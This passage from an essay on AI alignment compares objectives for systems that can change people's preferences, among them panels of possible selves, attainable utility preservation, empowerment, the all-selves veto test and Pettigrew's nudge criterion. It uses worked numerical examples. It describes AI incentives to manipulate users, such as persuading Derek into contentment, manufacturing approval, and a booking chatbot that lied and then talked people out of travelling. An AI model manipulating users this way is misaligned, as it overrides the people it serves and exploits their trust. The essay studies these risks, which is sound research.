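The second panel picks B, which is a bad mistake. Contented Derek gives full-time poetry 12, but B would lead to disillusioned Derek instead. A fixed panel protects only the selves someone thought to include, and this one gives disillusioned Derek no weight.

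Equal weights are not entirely neutral, because the result depends on how finely the designers divide the possible selves. Suppose they divide the contented self into four variants, who are content for slightly different reasons but score the plans identically. The panel now has seven members, B averages about 6.6 and E about 5.9, so the system makes Derek miserable. The result changes because the designers described one outlook in more detail than the others, even though none of the possible Dereks has changed his mind.

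Trying to fix this by giving more weight to whichever self the chosen plan produces would bring back the satisfaction term, along with the reward for producing a self who is easy to please.

### Keeping options open

A related group of methods scores what someone could still achieve after an action, as well as what the action itself brings about. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced one of them. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to R_N, alongside the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn from Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The agent pays a penalty proportional to

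Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is the action of doing nothing. The measure generalises the reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, which asks only which states the agent can still reach.

The method was originally meant to guard against designers' mistakes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent that keeps its ability to pursue other objectives can still do well after its designers correct the one they gave it. The auxiliary functions need not resemble the correct objective. Agents with randomly chosen functions completed their tasks and avoided side effects that nobody had told them to avoid. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that even one random function could be enough to prevent side effects in a more complicated simulation.

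A person who changes their mind is a little like a designer who corrects an objective, so one could try using Derek's possible selves as the auxiliary functions. The five-plan table doesn't show which plans stay open afterwards, so suppose that full-time poetry, with or without persuasion, makes him lose his job and rules out part-time poetry and wide study. The best plan still available would score 10 for the starting self and 12 for the contented self, as before. But the best score would fall from 2 to 0 for the disillusioned self and from 8 to 0 for the broadened self, a total loss of 10 points. With a penalty weight of μ, plan B scores 10 − 10μ and E scores 7, so E scores higher when μ is above 0.3.

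If Derek could give up full-time poetry whenever he liked, though, B would close off no options and incur no penalty at any μ. The system would keep him writing, miserable, with every alternative still open, because preserving the ability to serve a later self gives it no reason to use that ability.

The penalty also counts gains as changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. But suppose wide study opened up a new career that Derek's starting self would score 13, when the best previous option scored 10. E would then incur a penalty of 3μ. The system would choose B if μ were below 0.4 and part-time poetry (D) if it were above 0.4, and would never choose E. The same paper lists practical drawbacks of the original method: it has to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary function,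 and it provides no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues instead add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Alone, this reward would create an interference incentive. Derek's assistant might try to stop him from selling his house, because the sale would make some future tasks harder. The researchers remove this incentive by counting only tasks that would also have been possible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that this works when events don't involve chance. In their grid simulations, it also avoided side effects better than the common approach of penalising irreversible actions.

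Both methods measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what the person can do. A well-connected assistant might still be able to get Derek into any profession after he had lost his savings, his friends and the confidence to apply. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a proposal to reward an agent for a person's "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how much the person can control the world. Derek's losses would lower his empowerment even if the assistant could make up for them. *Constructive Alignment* also includes empowerment among its conditions for acceptable influence. But if his assistant has talked a contented Derek out of ever wanting to leave, he may be just as empowered as before, because he could still leave at any time.

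### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the all-selves test, drops the weights altogether. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in preference state θ would expect to give the events under policy π. The policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every θ the person could reach.

Inaction always passes the test, so a system that only has to pass it may do nothing useful. The full objective, ParetoUD, also requires the policy to be efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every self and better according to at least one.

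For Derek, plan B fails because his disillusioned self gives it −10 and his broadened self gives it −2. Plan C, which combines poetry with persuasion, also fails, with scores of −8 and −3 from the same two selves. D and E pass, and ParetoUD picks E because all four selves score it above D. This method doesn't compare one self's points with another's, so multiplying all of disillusioned Derek's scores by a thousand wouldn't change the result.

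The test also gives the system no direct reason to alter Derek, because every reachable self has a veto whether or not he ever exists. The two selves who would actually live under Plan C, the starting one and the contented one, both prefer it to inaction. If only these two had a veto, a system could get a plan approved by preventing the selves who would object from ever existing.

The drawback of a universal veto is that one self can block plans that would benefit all the others. If disillusioned Derek gave D and E −1 each, only inaction would remain, even though each of the other three selves would gain at least 5 points from either plan. ParetoUD also leaves Diana on her couch, because tired Diana objects to being nudged. In the original Derek example, where the system can only push him into poetry or leave him alone, it leaves him to his old life. It does better in the clickbait example,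 where it picks ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy that passes. They suggest that designers who find no unambiguously good action should ask whether to build the system at all.

A more capable system may face more vetoes, because the test counts every preference state the system could bring about. If an assistant were persuasive enough to make Derek despise all literature, the test would count that Derek's objection to plan E, even if the assistant had no intention of changing him. Carroll and colleagues restrict the test to reachable selves partly for simplicity, and they note that adding unreachable ones would make it stricter.

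Someone must also find out what all these selves think, including those who don't exist. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method in which researchers would group a large, varied set of people by their present state of mind, learn a reward function for each group, and estimate from past records how people move between states. To learn what a disillusioned Derek would say, they would ask disillusioned poets. This works only if people in the same state judge and change alike. Even small errors would add up. For example, if a good plan had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing with each self, it would pass with all of them about 81% of the time if there were four selves, but only about 8% of the time if there were fifty.

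### What unanimity leaves open

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or leave things as they are. The undecided self likes both careers equally, the cook prefers being a cook, and the teacher prefers being a teacher. All three selves rank staying undecided last. Both careers pass the test, and neither scores higher than the other for every self.

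ParetoUD permits the system to choose either career. Carroll and colleagues leave better ways of choosing for future work, but they mention the possibility of using a rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to share the gains fairly among the selves. Many such rules would require comparisons between selves, which the test had avoided. Breaking the tie in favour of the happier Taylor would also give the system an incentive to make one career seem more enjoyable than it was.

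The definition uses expected scores, so it allows some gambles. Suppose Derek's assistant could draw lots, with one chance in six of plan B and five chances in six of plan E. Disillusioned Derek would expect (−10 + 5 × 2)/6 = 0, the same as from inaction, and the other three selves would expect gains, so the gamble passes. It is also efficient, since the starting and contented selves prefer it to getting E for certain and no other mixture of the five plans does as well for everyone. ParetoUD could allow a one-in-six chance of the outcome the test was meant to prevent. Designers could prevent this by requiring every possible result of a policy to pass, but this would rule out any plan with even a small risk.

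Charlie's case is more troubling. Carroll and colleagues find that ParetoUD can select the warnings that frighten him into drinking two units of water. His starting self wanted him to drink two, and his anxious self, who would like three, still prefers two to one. Both selves approve, yet Charlie ends up anxious and rates his situation at −5, when before he rated it at −1. Each self compares the events while holding his own state of mind fixed, so no comparison includes the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess.

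### When someone would agree to a nudge

Philosophers came across the same gap in the debate about nudges. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, attributes the test of whether people judge themselves better off after a nudge to Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book. Carroll and colleagues credit the test to Paul and Sunstein, who had raised doubts about it.

Pettigrew gives an example of how badly the test can go wrong. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange them for any other. She would then be glad that someone had nudged her not to wait, but her later gladness is plainly a poor reason to nudge her.

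Requiring a person's agreement both before and after a nudge handles the case of Deborah, who doesn't now want to conceive while she is ill. Pettigrew shows that this requirement isn't enough either. In his two adoption cases, each self assigns a value to remaining child-free and to being a parent.

| | Happy Parent | Unhappy Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Self before adopting: child-free / parent | 12 / 8 | 120 / 128 |
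| Self after adopting: child-free / parent | 4 / 128 | 8 / 12 |
| Would the later self be glad of the nudge? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the nudge pass the all-selves test? | No | Yes |
| Does it pass Pettigrew's test? | Yes | No |

In the unhappy case, as in Charlie's, both selves approve of the choice and the harm comes from the change of self. Adopting takes the person from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew proposes replacing each self's immediate values with a weighted average over all the selves in a given life. In his illustration, the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. Before adoption, the unhappy parent's life is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for staying child-free. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after.

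Carroll and colleagues describe their test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's, though they note that he uses averages. This difference can reverse the verdict in either direction, as the table shows. In the happy case, the child-free self prefers to stay child-free, so the nudge fails the all-selves test. Pettigrew's average for becoming a parent is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free, so his rule allows the nudge. When he introduces the case, he remarks that such a nudge does not seem legitimate. Yet on these numbers, his rule approves it beforehand if the future parent gets any weight above one-thirtieth, because that parent is so delighted.

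This makes the rule risky for a system that can produce delight. With the same three-to-one weights, Derek's averages before full-time poetry favour it by 5 to 0, but afterwards they are −5, so plan B fails. Plan C passes with 8.5 before and 9.5 after, and E passes with 7.25 and 7.75. A system that maximised the earlier average among the plans that passed would talk Derek into contentment. Pettigrew does apply his test to imagined people who have all the relevant evidence and don't think irrationally, which would expose some dishonest persuasion. He also allows its use only if the nudger knows the weights that a person gives their other selves, or has strong evidence of the weights the person would choose.

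In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that for life-changing decisions the criterion may give no single answer, because people could be happy with their choice either way. Taylor is in that position. Paul and Sunstein think that appealing directly to welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives are comparable.

### Restricting the means

All of these designs evaluate a change in someone's preferences by its results. Another approach is to restrict the methods a system can use, by forbidding it to change people's minds through deception, threats or isolation from other opinions, even if those people approve of the outcome.

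Rules like these don't protect Derek by themselves, because his assistant can carry out plan B using only sincere encouragement. If his starting preferences still determine the score, B wins with 10 points and he is miserable. The rules are more useful when combined with a satisfaction term. If they exclude plan C and the later self's score counts half as much as the starting self's, B is worth 5, D is worth 9 and E is worth 11. Derek's later judgment can now improve the choice, because the system can no longer manufacture it.

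However, the rules may not exclude every version of plan C. If the persuasion were only honest advice, C would still be allowed, and with the same satisfaction term it would win with 13 points. That may be the right result if Derek is content with his life for good reasons.

The satisfaction term still rewards any means of influence the rules don't cover. For example, Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot stopped lying and talked people out of travelling instead. A list of forbidden methods is safest when the objective doesn't reward approval, but it then does less to protect the later self.

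### What people want to want

Designers could also ask people which changes to their preferences they would welcome. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. *Constructive Alignment* places such wishes in a layer of preferences about which motives should govern a person's actions, separate from short-term wants and practical goals. A starting-preference objective can reward an assistant for keeping a smoker away from cigarettes, but not for helping the craving fade, because R_θ0 scores only events.

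Carroll and colleagues suggest adding reward functions that score moves from one preference state to another, and these could reward both. Derek's starting self would then add or subtract points for what each plan turns him into. Plan B leads E by 3 points on his original scores, so E overtakes B if he would subtract more than 3 points for becoming disillusioned and none for having a broader outlook. Plan C leads E by only 1 point, so even a mild dislike of being talked into contentment rules it out.

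An objective like this deliberately gives the system a control incentive over the person's preferences. Unlike a satisfaction term, it lets the starting self decide which changes earn points and gives none for the later self's pleasure in them. Relying on the starting self also limits whom the objective protects. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so he might not penalize disillusionment at all. A Bob who already believed in conspiracy theories could ask never to have doubts, which would give the system a new reason to prevent them.

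Asking people what they want to want can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering a question. In one well-known experiment, participants favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the figures were equivalent. A system that chooses how to ask Derek about the man he hopes to become may influence his answer, and then earn points for acting on it.

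### Which changes are legitimate?

Both rules about means and wishes about wants raise the question of when a change in someone's values is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite a work by Nora Ammann that calls this "the problem of legitimate value change" in its title. They regard the problem as unresolved and offer ParetoUD as a way to avoid solving it first. *Constructive Alignment* instead proposes that people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, "reflectively endorsed", grounded in good evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering.

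Each condition needs interpretation, which can be difficult, as with endorsement. Many liberal philosophers accept that nobody forms their goals alone, since families, schools and friends all shape them. On one influential view, which Pettigrew discusses, people are still autonomous if they endorse their goals after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. But a happy parent whom the government had nudged into adopting a child could meet that test. So could a contented Derek, if the persuasion had also led him to approve of its methods.

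Pettigrew still thinks a government would be wrong to nudge people in this way when they have not yet settled how much their future selves should count and would have chosen to remain child-free. He objects because of who is doing the shaping. He compares the nudge to compulsory party propaganda in schools, and extends the objection to any actor with great power over someone's life. An assistant that someone consults every day for years could come to have that sort of power. The objection applies even when the person is glad of the result, so it is useful against systems that are good at making people feel that way.

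He is more willing to allow a nudge towards goals that people would have set if they had thought about them. The evidence would usually be statistical. If nearly everyone like Derek who considered the matter came to want a broader education, his assistant could encourage plan E without imposing a foreign goal on him. This limits the assistant to changes the person would have chosen, and it requires evidence from people whose reflections had not already been shaped by the assistant or others like it.

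Rules about legitimacy can be useful even if nobody can define it, because they can prohibit clear abuses and leave doubtful cases to judgement. Carroll and colleagues point out that people have no general theory of how to help someone whose values are changing, but often manage to help in ways that others find acceptable. Teachers and therapists, for example, change people as part of their work. *Constructive Alignment* adds that doctors already distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those that arise from coercion or illness, and rely on that distinction when they ask for consent.

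This reply is stronger for human helpers than for systems that optimise. A therapist who follows an incomplete code of conduct usually shares its purpose and isn't looking for gaps in it. A system rewarded for its users' approval might find those gaps, and it could try them out on many more people than any therapist will meet.
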